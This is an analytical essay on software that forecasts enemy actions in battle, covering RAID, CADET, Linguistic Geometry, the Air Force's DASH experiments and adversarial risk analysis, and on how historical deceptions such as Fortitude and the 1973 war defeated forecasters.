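To infer a real Red team's personality, BEE repeatedly creates eight simulated copies of the team, called ghosts, each with a different personality. It places them on a map of the battle as it was 30 minutes ago and lets them move through the recorded events, much faster than real time. When they reach the present, BEE compares their positions with the team's actual position. If the team pulled back when shooting started nearby, a ghost with little fear will probably have gone forward and ended up in the wrong street, while a more fearful ghost may be close to the team's actual position.

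BEE then combines the personalities of the most accurate ghosts to make new ghosts, which it sends back to the start of the 30 minutes. It repeats this throughout the battle, so its estimate can change if the team starts to behave differently. The best ghosts also continue into the future, where they leave pheromones of their own, so each side's ghosts react to the other's. BEE's forecast is the path along which the pheromones guided a ghost most strongly. The battle had about 50 units and required about 24,000 ghosts at once, which ordinary PCs could run because each ghost was so simple.

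### How accurate was it?

Parunak and colleagues tested BEE in wargames with human players. One Red player secretly made two of his four units cowards and the other two aggressive "Rambos". He followed his commander's orders until something happened that would trigger a unit's emotion, then acted it out. BEE received only the units' positions.

| Unit played as | Identified correctly | Identified as the opposite | Not identified |
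|---|---|---|---|
| Coward | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Rambo | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The Rambos usually died before BEE had enough data on them. The percentages for cowards correspond to 15 out of 22, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to over 80 percent. According to the game's logs, the only coward that BEE classified as a Rambo had been rushing towards Blue's soldiers.

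The table does not show how often BEE wrongly labelled ordinary units. Parunak and colleagues wrote that it sometimes called other units cowardly or brave, and that these labels were appropriate because the units had fled or stood their ground. But by that standard, it is correct to call any retreating team cowardly, whatever its reason for retreating. Suppose Red has 20 teams, two of them cowardly, and BEE finds 68 percent of the cowards but also labels 10 percent of the rest as cowardly (an invented figure). It would then label about three teams as cowardly, most of them wrongly.

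Parunak and colleagues tested BEE's forecasts of where units would be in 15 minutes against a stronger baseline, a game-theoretic program. They measured error as the radius of a circle around each forecast large enough to contain the actual unit half the time. BEE had the smaller typical error in all but two missions, one of which was roughly a tie. Its median error was also lower than that of military staff. But BEE used terrain, threats and likely goals as well as emotions, so its success does not show how much the emotions contributed. Running it again with fear and anger switched off would have tested this directly.

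### From actions to emotion and intent

BEE got its list of likely goals from a belief network, a set of possible causes and effects linked by probabilities. The places where a team might carry out those goals acted like extra pheromones, attracting the team's ghosts. Ownby and Kott describe RAID's network as linking actions, emotions, goals, desires and dispositions, and as including the enemy's cultural and military preferences. Observed behaviour changes the estimate of a team's mental state, which changes the estimate of what it will try to do next.

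An invented example shows why it helps to consider emotion and intent together. A Red team falls back under fire. Beforehand, Blue thought there was a 20 percent chance that the team was cowardly and an independent 10 percent chance that it had orders to lure Blue into an ambush. A team with such orders would fall back 90 percent of the time, a cowardly team without them 70 percent, and any other team 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, the retreat raises the probability of cowardice to 50 percent and the probability of ambush orders to 31 percent.

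Blue then spots a machine gun hidden beside the team's line of retreat. Blue would expect to see one 80 percent of the time if there were an ambush and 10 percent otherwise. The probability of an ambush rises to 78 percent, and the probability of cowardice falls to 29 percent. Cowardice becomes less likely only because the gun supports another explanation for the retreat. A program that scored cowardice separately would have left its probability at 50 percent.

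### Does "cowardly" mean anything?

RAID showed some of these estimates to the commander as short labels. Ownby and Kott report that in one mission RAID labelled a Red team on Blue's flank as cowardly. The commander decided not to reinforce the flank and kept advancing, and the Red team never attacked. This shows how the label could be useful, but the team might have stayed where it was for some other reason.

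Such labels may describe noise. With nine adjustable personality scores and only half an hour of movement to explain, some ghost will probably end up in the right place by chance. The wargames provide some evidence against this, because the player had chosen the cowards in advance and BEE was not given his choices. But he acted out cowardice much as the program defined it, by avoiding combat and moving away from Blue. Real fear may look different, since a frightened soldier might freeze or shoot wildly.

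Different inner states can produce the same behaviour, as can different sets of rewards. Parunak and colleagues argued that this matters little for prediction as long as conditions stay the same. On that view, "cowardly" is only shorthand for a tendency to move away from gunfire. But a commander may also take the word to mean that the team will surrender easily or abandon its wounded, which the BEE research never tested.

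The label "foreign fighter" is harder to defend. Ownby and Kott wrote that it would give the commander a sense of a team's motivation and zeal, and possibly of its skill. They reported how well RAID detected emotions but gave no results for this label. The label also combines a fact about where people come from with guesses about how they fight. Some foreign volunteers are experienced and determined, while others have had little training. If the network classifies them all as zealots, it may treat a real attempt to surrender as a trick.

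Cultural knowledge can still be useful, since training and doctrine affect how people fight. A fair way to test a label would be to fit the model to the first hour of a battle, then predict the second hour with and without the label. If the label did not improve the predictions, the commander would be better off without it. The test should include ordinary teams, to count false alarms, and Red players who have not been told how the program defines fear. For "foreign fighter", the test would also have to show that the label adds information beyond what can be inferred from the team's own behaviour.

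Parunak and colleagues also suggested probing the enemy, much as Blue could vary its guarding to learn what Red values. A frightened team and a team waiting in ambush may both stay still while Blue is far away. If Blue flies a drone low over them, the frightened team is more likely to run.

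## How does a program plan moves and countermoves in a battle?

Predicting that one frightened team will run is only a small part of planning a battle. The commander also has to decide how his own units will respond, predict what Red will do next, and plan his next move. He has to do this for dozens of units that all move at once.

### Too many moves to check

Suppose 30 Blue units and 20 Red units can each stay in place or move in one of four directions every minute. That allows 5^50, or about 10^35, combinations of moves in one minute and about 10^1,048 in half an hour. By comparison, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that an exhaustive search of chess would have to examine about 10^120 positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

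Kott and Ownby gave even larger figures for RAID. They also planned to make the problem harder in each phase of the programme and allow less time to solve it.

| Phase | Size of the problem | How far ahead to predict | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 10^8,000 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Over 10^20,000 | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| 3 | Over 10^50,000 | 5 hours | 30 seconds |

Their figure for chess was only 10^32, so they were probably not counting the same thing as Shannon. But by any of these counts, a battle is far too large to search exhaustively, so a practical program has to ignore almost every possible move.

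### CADET's rules

CADET, the planning tool that Kott helped develop, considers only the enemy responses specified in its rules. As Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) explain in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, an officer enters the commander's sketch of the operation as 2 to 20 broad tasks, such as a battalion attacking along a certain route, and includes what the staff expects the enemy to do. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET expands this into a plan with up to 500 detailed tasks, plus routes, timings, losses and supplies.

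CADET adds 10 to 20 tasks at a time, and schedules and routes them before adding more. This matters because a unit that arrives a few minutes late may find the enemy already there and need a different task. If CADET runs into a problem, such as too little ammunition, it finishes the plan and highlights the problem rather than going back to try another plan. The officer can then change the sketch or accept the risk.

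CADET plans for enemy responses with a method that staffs also use by hand, called action, reaction and counteraction. Suppose a Blue brigade has to pass through the positions of another Blue brigade to attack. The Army calls this a forward passage of lines, and it exposes both brigades to artillery. When CADET adds the passage to the plan, a rule checks whether Red has artillery within range. If so, CADET adds a Red barrage that starts 15 to 30 minutes before the passage. The barrage triggers another rule, which adds Blue tasks to find the Red guns and fire back at them. CADET then looks for units to carry out these tasks, so that Blue's guns can be ready before Red fires, and estimates the resulting losses and ammunition use.

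The chain stops there. Kott and colleagues found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, because uncertainty builds up with each step. If each step had a 60 percent chance of happening as predicted, for example, two in a row would have a 36 percent chance and three a 22 percent chance.

CADET does not compare Red's possible moves and pick the best one. Kott and colleagues acknowledged that CADET might predict a reaction an intelligent enemy would never try, one that would leave Red too exposed to Blue's counteraction, and that much of the plan would then be wrong. For instance, Red might hold its fire during the passage because it expects Blue to shoot back. The experts who wrote the rules tried to allow for likely counteractions but could not foresee every situation.

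Kott and colleagues had considered other methods. An older program, the Adversarial Planner, predicted Red's response by finding something Blue's action depended on and a Red action that would remove it. The researchers doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves if they could not follow how the program worked them out. They decided against game theory because it generates its own strategy, whereas CADET had to follow the commander's, and because it suited movement and shooting better than tasks such as coordination between units. They accepted that CADET would therefore have little ability to devise a strategy.

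### What the blind test measured

To test the quality of CADET's plans, Kott and colleagues took five scenarios for brigade attacks from past Army exercises and compared the plans officers had written at the time with plans CADET produced from the same sketches. A retired officer first edited CADET's plans, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries. Nine judges, nearly all of them colonels, lieutenant colonels or majors, each graded four plans without knowing how they had been made, using a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 meant typical quality.

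CADET's plans scored 4.2 on average and the officers' plans 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with an estimated 16 for each officers' plan. The saving is probably real, even though people familiar with similar exercises estimated the 16 hours and the 0.4 excludes the time needed to enter the sketch.

The grades are weaker evidence. Nine judges graded four plans each, which gives only 36 reviews, and the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. If half the reviews were of CADET's plans, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.5 points in the officers' favour to 1.1 points in CADET's.

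Presentation may have affected the scores as much as content did. The researchers also tidied the spelling and terminology in copies of the officers' plans to make them look machine-made, and added spelling mistakes to copies of CADET's plans. The unaltered plans averaged 4.4 for CADET and 3.9 for the officers. The overall averages imply that the officers' plans scored about 5 after tidying, although their content had not changed. With so few reviews, that increase could be due to chance.

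The judges were also grading plans on paper, so the test could not show how the plans would do against an enemy. Some officers had worried that an enemy could easily predict a computer's plans. In a later experiment at Fort Leavenworth, a team of eight officers using CADET and other tools worked faster than a team planning by hand and produced plans of similar quality. Kott and colleagues thought this result dispelled the worry, but they don't describe anyone trying to predict the plans.

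CADET worked backwards from key events that a human had already put in the sketch. It did not look ahead, reason about deception or invent a strategy. Its plans still seemed to anticipate Red several moves ahead, and the judges never complained that it had neglected the enemy, but Kott's *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* calls this foresight "largely an illusion". CADET is therefore mainly a tool for planning Blue's side. Its predictions about Red come from the staff who fill in the sketch and the experts who wrote the rules.

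### Linguistic Geometry

Boris Stilman's Linguistic Geometry compares different moves for both sides. It grew out of his work on computer chess with Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, and is designed to copy the way a strong player ignores most of the board. It is called "linguistic" because it represents chains of moves as strings of symbols, which it generates with formal grammars.

The program starts with a goal, such as destroying a target, and a unit that could achieve it. It finds the paths the unit could take, then the enemy paths that could intercept it, then the friendly paths that could stop the interceptors, and so on. In *A Linguistic Geometry for 3D Strategic Planning*, Stilman calls the resulting network a zone. In one of his illustrations, an attacker needs four steps to reach its target. Two defenders are each two steps from the point the attacker reaches on its third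 step, so either could intercept it. A second attacking unit can threaten one defender's route, and a third defender can try to stop that unit. A defender four steps from the interception point would arrive too late, so the program would leave it out.

The program never has to consider most possible moves, because they don't belong to any zone. Kott and Ownby describe how, for RAID, the method grouped such chains of moves and countermoves into clusters, one goal and one unit at a time. It then searched for the best moves among the clusters, which were far fewer than the individual moves.

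Stilman demonstrated the method on a simplified space battle, in which a few vehicles moved around an 8 × 8 × 8 grid. His program found a win for White after examining 152 moves. White first appeared to win easily, but the program then found a defence that let Black draw. It overcame that defence by changing one of White's early moves, using a threat it had found near the end of another line of play.

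Stilman estimated that a conventional search would need about 30^25 moves, or roughly 10^37. This overstates the advantage, because 30^25 is the size of the whole tree, and the standard way of skipping moves that cannot affect the result would, at best, leave about 10^19, which is still far more than 152. But Stilman acknowledged that the problem was close to chess. The sides took turns, only one vehicle moved at a time, and both sides could see everything.

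Later versions were more realistic. The software described in *LG-PACKAGE* (Stilman, Yakhnis and Umanskiy, 2010) gives each group of units its own picture of the battle, based on what its sensors detect and what other groups report, sometimes after a delay. The program plans each group's moves from that picture alone, so a simulated Red team can walk into an ambush it has not detected. The program lowers its confidence in a sighting over time, and lowers it faster if a sensor checks the spot and finds nothing.

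Linguistic Geometry thus comes closer than CADET to predicting an enemy, but it predicts only how a competent Red would carry out a given mission. In the 2010 software, the user assigned missions such as attacking or defending. If Blue's staff entered an attack on site A as Red's mission, the program could work out a good way for Red to do it, but the forecast would be useless if Red was really going to B. Stilman, Yakhnis and Umanskiy (2010) also explain in *Linguistic Geometry* that the program builds its strategies from a limited set of zone types, and that they had to discover new types for different military operations. The program may therefore miss a manoeuvre that fits none of its types.

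The US Army tried a version called LG-RAID in four field exercises at Fort Dix, with live actors playing the enemy. Stevens, Eifert and colleagues (2015), in *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance*, say that it predicts enemy activity in "a highly reliable and efficient manner". Their evidence was a questionnaire in which 11 soldiers gave it an average of 4.27 out of 5 for preventing surprise. But the soldiers were rating whether the location of the estimated threat was easy to understand, so they could give a high score to a clear map that showed the enemy in the wrong place. Stevens and colleagues, who included Stilman and his company's chief software architect, did not report how often the forecasts were right.

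### Learning the moves by self-play

A program can learn moves and countermoves by playing against a copy of itself in a simulated battle, with no need for CADET's rules or Stilman's zones. As the program tries moves for Blue, the copy playing Red learns to exploit the bad ones. In the forward passage of lines, the Red copy might learn to shell the passage, and then to hold its fire once the Blue copy began to shoot back effectively, even though nobody had written down either response in advance.

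Such a program still uses a copy of itself as Red, so it predicts how a strong player would act, which may differ from how a particular enemy acts. The results also depend on the simulator. If simulated artillery takes longer to open fire than real artillery, the program may underestimate the danger of a passage of lines.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to test whether software could help officers produce courses of action faster. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

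In the second, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools for choosing which weapon to use against a given target. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans were unworkable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

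The Department of War's more favourable account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was as accurate as the human teams. It also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000, and a minute may not be enough to find subtle errors.

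The third experiment, in September, used more complicated problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. In the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people's plans.

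The comparison favoured the software, because it set the 97 percent achieved by the best of several tools against a typical human figure of 48 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds that the organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing material beforehand so that its software could use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

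CADET needed only 20 seconds to produce a brigade's plan two decades earlier, so the DASH tools' speed was less of an advance than it might seem, although the problems were different. The DASH tools had to weigh risk, fuel, timing and routes, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions any prediction of how an enemy would respond. On this evidence, the tools plan only for Blue. A bomber's route could count as viable in such a test but get the bomber shot down if Red saw the refuelling aircraft take off and moved a missile battery. To plan for that, the software would need information about what Red can see, where its batteries could go and what it is trying to protect.

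## What must be known about the enemy?

Software that plans only for Blue needs little more than a map, a target and the state of Blue's own forces. Predicting Red takes at least six more kinds of information, most of which are harder to get and easier for Red to falsify. The times in this table are rough judgements for a battle like the one for the four buildings.

| Input | Who supplies it | How fast it goes stale | Can Red falsify it? |
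|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, weather and civilians | Engineers, weather officers, civil affairs staff | Maps in months, weather in hours | Hardly, though it can block a street |
| Blue's own state | Blue's units and supply staff | Minutes | Hardly |
| Red's strength and location | Patrols, drones, radio intercepts | Minutes to hours | Easily, by hiding or using decoys |
| Red's capabilities | Intelligence databases, captured weapons | Weeks to years | Partly, by hiding new weapons or showing off fake ones |
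| Red's doctrine | Red's manuals, exercises and past battles | Months to years | Partly, by training one way and fighting another |
| Red's aims | Higher headquarters, informers, intercepts | Sometimes overnight | Easily, by lying |
| Red's beliefs about Blue | Estimates of what Red has seen, and Red's reactions | Minutes to hours | Easily, by faking a reaction |
| Red's decision process | Files on its leaders, defectors | Years, or until a new leader takes over | Partly, by spreading stories about its leaders |

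Kott and Milks divided a commander's information into inputs that are "relatively immune to adversarial manipulation" and inputs that Red can distort. The first group includes the first two rows and the locations of markets and places of worship. The second includes everything about Red, even its tactics, morale and competence, which a staff could easily mistake for settled facts. Kott and Milks warned that Red could lead Blue to wrong conclusions that Red can partly predict. Such errors are worse than ordinary mistakes because Red can plan around them.

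Even the safer inputs can mislead Blue. Red cannot change the record of where its roadside bombs went off last month, but it chose those places. If Red spent the month bombing the west road to keep Blue off it, Blue could draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record.

Red's beliefs about Blue are probably the hardest input to obtain, because Blue can only infer them. According to Kott and Ownby, RAID's deception software was meant to account for what Red knew about Blue, what Red thought Blue's sensors could detect, and how much effort each kind of deception would require from Red. A user could also enter an estimate of how many Red forces were hidden.

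Software adds a risk because its users may not notice false inputs. *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998) examined how an enemy could attack the information that a commander's decision aids depend on. The researchers recommended more research on that information and on how far people trust the aids.

### How a staff gathers the inputs

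Armies collect much of this through intelligence preparation, which a staff starts before the fight and updates during it. The U.S. Army's manual, as amended in January 2021, divides the work into four steps. The staff defines the area and what matters in it, works out how terrain, weather and civilians will affect both sides, evaluates the enemy, and then determines the enemy's possible courses of action. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin uses the Army's newer name for the process, intelligence preparation of the operational environment.

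The intelligence officer leads this work but depends on the rest of the staff. Engineers find out how much weight a bridge can bear and where Red would put obstacles. The artillery officer estimates where Red's guns would go, and the logistics officer looks for Red's supply routes. The staff may fill gaps with assumptions, as long as the commander knows they are assumptions.

In the third step, the staff builds a model of how Red would fight if terrain did not constrain it. The model covers Red's usual layout, its preferred tactics, peculiarities such as a fuel shortage, and the equipment whose loss would hurt it most. In the fourth step, the staff fits this model to the real map. If Red prefers to place its positions 1 to 1.5 kilometres apart but the terrain does not allow it, the staff spreads them out. The staff also marks how far Red could advance by each hour, using the speeds in Red's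 doctrine adjusted for the terrain.

A staff can use this method to estimate the positions of unseen Red units, but only if Red more or less follows its doctrine, and guerrillas may not have one. The manual therefore also has analysts ask what jobs an operation requires and who could do them. For example, an attacking force needs someone to warn it of approaching troops. That could be an infantry platoon with thermal sensors or a civilian with a mobile phone at a third-floor window. The manual lists resistance to deception as one benefit of this approach, which is plausible because Red can disguise its lookout more easily than it can do without one.

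To understand the enemy's aims and decision-making, the staff keeps files on the character, schooling and families of enemy leaders. It also asks how the enemy organisation replaces lost leaders and whether it settles disputes by violence or discussion. In one of the manual's examples, a brigade is preparing a show of force against a dictatorship. Its intelligence officer uses the brigade's own files to assess the equipment and training of two enemy brigades, but relies on a distant joint intelligence centre to study the dictator's recent decisions and model how he behaves in a political crisis.

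Once the staff has its list of possible enemy actions, it looks for indicators, which are information that suggests Red has adopted or rejected one of them. Indicators of an attack include massed armour and artillery, command posts close to the front, more patrols, and civilians leaving the area. The staff chooses to watch places where each course of action would look different.

Massed armour may precede an attack, a feint or an exercise, so it does little to distinguish between them. The manual also lists feints among the signs of an attack, because Red may be using one to cover a real attack elsewhere.

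### Forecasting from uncertain values

Even a thorough file on Red's leader will not contain a number for how much he values site A. Adversarial risk analysis lets Blue forecast Red's action without that number. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) described the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, intending it for counterterrorism and competition between companies. Blue assigns probabilities to the values Red might have and works out Red's best choice for each. The forecast probability of an action is the total probability of the values that would lead Red to choose it.

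In the two-site example, suppose that Blue guards A 80 percent of the time, that Red knows this, and that Red values B at 1. Blue doesn't know Red's value for A, which we can call v:

Red's expected gain from attacking A = 0.2 × v

Red's expected gain from attacking B = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Red should therefore attack A if v is above 4. If Blue thinks v is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 6, the chance of an attack on A is (6 − 4) / 5, or 40 percent. If Blue uses a range of 2 to 8 instead, the chance is (8 − 4) / 6, or about 67 percent. Blue's staff might find both ranges reasonable, and no sensor can show which is right. Red's past attacks may help Blue estimate v, but many values can fit the same behaviour.

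The error matters only if Blue gives up its 80–20 mix to act on the forecast, because the mix loses 0.8 on average whichever site Red attacks. If Red still expects the mix, Blue should always guard A when the forecast chance of an attack on A is above 20 percent, and always guard B when it is below. For a range that starts at 1, the forecast passes 20 percent when the top of the range is 4.75. A staff that set the top at 4.5 would forecast a 14 percent chance of an attack on A, guard B, and expect to lose 0.57. If the right range was 1 to 6, Blue would lose 1.6 on average, twice the average loss under the mix.

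The forecast is just as sensitive to what Red believes about Blue. If Red thinks Blue guards A only 70 percent of the time, it will attack A whenever v is above 2.33. With v ranging from 1 to 6, the chance of an attack on A rises from 40 to 73 percent, although neither Red's values nor Blue's plan has changed.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in an overview also called *Adversarial risk analysis*, present the method as an alternative to game theory. Blue can assign probabilities to Red's values, capabilities, beliefs and style of reasoning. The two sides can start from different probabilities, unlike in the standard version of Harsanyi's games.

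Writing down a range for v also forces Blue to state its assumptions. A staff that announces only that Red will probably attack B has also made an assumption about v, but nobody can see or challenge it. If the range is written down, another officer can try a different one, and the staff can tell the commander that the chance of an attack on A is between 40 and 67 percent.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

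In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to forecast whether the West would launch a surprise nuclear attack. Its main intelligence service, the KGB, used a computer model and a long list of indicators. The effort was known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) described the computer model in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a top-secret review declassified in 2015. The model contained 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. It rated Soviet power relative to US power, which was set at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

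The model measured capabilities, but the KGB treated the result as evidence of American aims. Its analysts assumed that the United States might strike first if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they read a falling score as a growing danger of attack. But the score could fall because the Soviet economy had a bad year, even if Washington had decided nothing. If the assumption was wrong, new data could not correct the forecast.

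Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe the indicators in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. A 1984 KGB catalogue listed 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. Some mirrored what the Soviet Union's own alliance would do before a war, such as slaughtering cattle in large numbers and stockpiling oil. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to some extent. The files do not show how much weight each one carried or how many would have counted as a warning.

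Without such a threshold, a long list produces constant alarms. If each of the 226 indicators had a 5 percent chance of appearing in an ordinary month (an invented figure), collectors would find about 11 every month even when no attack was coming. A large NATO exercise could trigger many more, because it involves moving troops, changing communications and putting on protective gear.

Counting such signs as separate evidence is a serious mistake. Suppose ten indicators appear, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If they are independent, they multiply the odds of an attack by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 9 percent. If all ten come from one exercise, and that exercise is twice as likely before an attack, the chance rises only to 2 in 10,000.

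The KGB's instructions also affected what its collectors reported. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said officers abroad had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. Reassuring evidence had little effect. The KGB and the Stasi had agents at NATO headquarters and knew that its crisis procedures were designed to warn of an attack from the East, but they concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to launch one.

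Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that fear and reporting reinforced each other. The Stasi files support much of his description of RYAN, but Fischer, a retired CIA officer, points out that Gordievsky was wrong to say the programme began winding down in mid-1984, when the KGB was expanding it. The East Germans began collecting systematically only in 1985, so their files are more informative about how RYAN worked in later years than about its effect during the worst of the tension.

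Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were and how dangerous the events of November 1983 were. That month, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Some historians consider this the most dangerous moment of the Cold War apart from the Cuban missile crisis, while others see it as much less dramatic.

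The Board concluded that the fear was genuine and criticised 1984 US intelligence estimates for dismissing it as propaganda. Fischer thinks the leaders were nervous but not terrified. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the Soviet statements reflected both fear and propaganda. The computer's influence is also uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent the computer's results to the Politburo every month, but the Board found no evidence that the Politburo based any contingency plans on them.

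The Board found that American analysts had written confidently about Soviet intentions in 1984 while knowing very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. They also lacked information about their own side, because US officials had trouble matching Soviet moves to secret American activities that might have provoked them.

The Board recommended that analysts list each plausible explanation and rate both its likelihood and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought the Soviet fear was probably not real. But if it was real, ignoring it could have led to nuclear war, while wrongly rejecting the other explanations was much less dangerous.

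The United States may have added to the fear by accident. The FBI noted that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had given the other side material on military programmes and strategies that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. The KGB was asking its sources for that kind of evidence.

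## How does deception defeat these models?

If American double agents did add to Soviet fears of a first strike, they probably did so by accident. A deliberate deceiver finds out what evidence the other side is looking for and supplies it. His skill matters as much as the quality of the software. Kott and Milks pointed out that a program may estimate the enemy's situation well against one deceiver and badly against another, so a test against a clumsy enemy is a poor guide to results against a clever one.

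A deceiver can plant evidence or change what his victim thinks a true warning sign means. He can also exploit a possibility that the victim has ruled out, reason further ahead than the victim, or hide what he wants.

### Planted evidence

In early 1944 German commanders expected an Allied invasion of France but did not know where it would come. Operation Fortitude aimed to convince them that the main landing would be not in Normandy but at the Pas de Calais, where the crossing from England is shortest. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, named General George Patton as its commander, and gave it dummy landing craft and radio traffic. Double agents working for Britain reported on it to Germany. Three days after the Normandy landings, the most trusted of them, Juan Pujol, told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack was still to come. Germany kept strong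 forces near Calais for weeks.

Analysts can allow for agents' mistakes by trusting a report more when several agents agree, but this works only if the mistakes are honest. Suppose an analyst is undecided between Calais and Normandy, and thinks each of his agents is right 80 percent of the time. If three agents all report Calais, Bayes' rule makes Calais 98 percent likely. If he also allows a 10 percent chance that the enemy controls all three and would have them report Calais whatever the truth, the figure falls to 84 percent.

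With ten agents who all report Calais, the probability of Calais falls further, to 66 percent. Ten honest agents who are each right 80 percent of the time would all give the right answer only about one time in nine, so complete agreement is a sign that the agents are controlled. An analyst who ignored the possibility of control would be practically certain of Calais. In fact, Britain controlled virtually all of Germany's agents in the country.

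Historians disagree about how much Fortitude achieved. Many German commanders already expected the landing at Calais, so the Allies only had to strengthen that belief. Allied bombing of bridges and railways also slowed German reinforcements. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the operation and later compared it with captured German records, gave most of the credit to the double agents rather than the dummy equipment.

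Evidence can also be planted in a route, as with the column that took the north road to look as if it was heading for the bridge. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, worked out how far such a trick can go. They imagined a convoy taking an important passenger to one of several places, watched by someone who will send an assassin once he knows which. He infers the destination by comparing costs, as in their earlier method. They calculated how close the convoy can get to its real destination before he must rank it first:

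Distance = (c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the shortest distance from the start to the real destination, b is the shortest distance from the start to a decoy, and c is the distance between the two places. If both places are 10 kilometres from the start and 6 kilometres apart, the result is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3 kilometres. The convoy can therefore keep the observer guessing wrongly, or undecided, until the last 3 kilometres. If there are several decoys, the one that gives the smallest result is the most useful.

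Masters and Sardina then tested different routes on 50 problems set on video-game maps. The table shows how many routes were still deceptive halfway to the point where every route gives the destination away, and just before that point.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
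| Directly to the limit, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Shortest that is always deceptive | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Complete deception added only 15 percent to the journey, while going to the decoy first added 74 percent. The second route would probably be less convincing to a person, who would see the convoy pass the decoy without stopping. It would still fool the program, because the program ignores the route taken so far.

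These results assume that the observer does not expect deception, which Masters and Sardina considered reasonable for a first encounter. Their later *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) presents a method that adjusts its confidence when the agent's behaviour looks inefficient. Military deception is also usually longer and more elaborate than a single misleading journey. Fortitude took months and needed agents, radio operators and fake camps to support the same story.

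### Conditioning

Israel had largely accurate evidence before the October 1973 war. Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises that year, and called up and released reservists about 20 times. In May, when war seemed possible, Israel put its forces on alert and called up some reservists. Its military intelligence service had thought an attack unlikely, and none came. At the start of October, Egypt massed its forces again for what it said was another exercise, and military intelligence again judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

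A program that learns from experience would make the same mistake. Suppose Blue starts with no idea how often a Red build-up leads to an attack, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n harmless build-ups, Bayes' rule gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) that the next one will lead to an attack. That chance is 50 percent at the start, about 8 percent after 10 build-ups and less than 5 percent after 20.

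Suppose Blue loses 1 point by mobilising and 15 by being caught unprepared. Blue should then mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 15. After 14 harmless build-ups, the formula puts the chance at 1 in 16, so Blue should not mobilise. But Red can do the same calculation, hold 14 exercises and attack on the fifteenth. The formula fails because it assumes that build-ups lead to attacks at a fixed but unknown rate, when Red chooses which build-up ends in an attack.

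False alarms also affect which advisers people trust. Israel's military intelligence had been right in May, when others were more worried, so its reassurance in October was more persuasive.

Conditioning only partly explains the surprise. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's air bases and cities, so Israeli analysts would have doubted an attack even without the exercises. Historians disagree about whether the scare in May was a deliberate deception or a real attack that Egypt and Syria postponed.

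Israel could see much of the build-up, so better sensors would not necessarily have helped. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models an observer with limited attention and memory, and shows that it can form false beliefs and keep them even when nothing is hidden from it.

### A missing hypothesis

Before 7 October 2023, Israeli military intelligence thought that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. According to inquiries that the Israeli military published in February 2025, the military had assumed that Hamas could invade through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes. On 7 October, thousands of attackers crossed into Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages.

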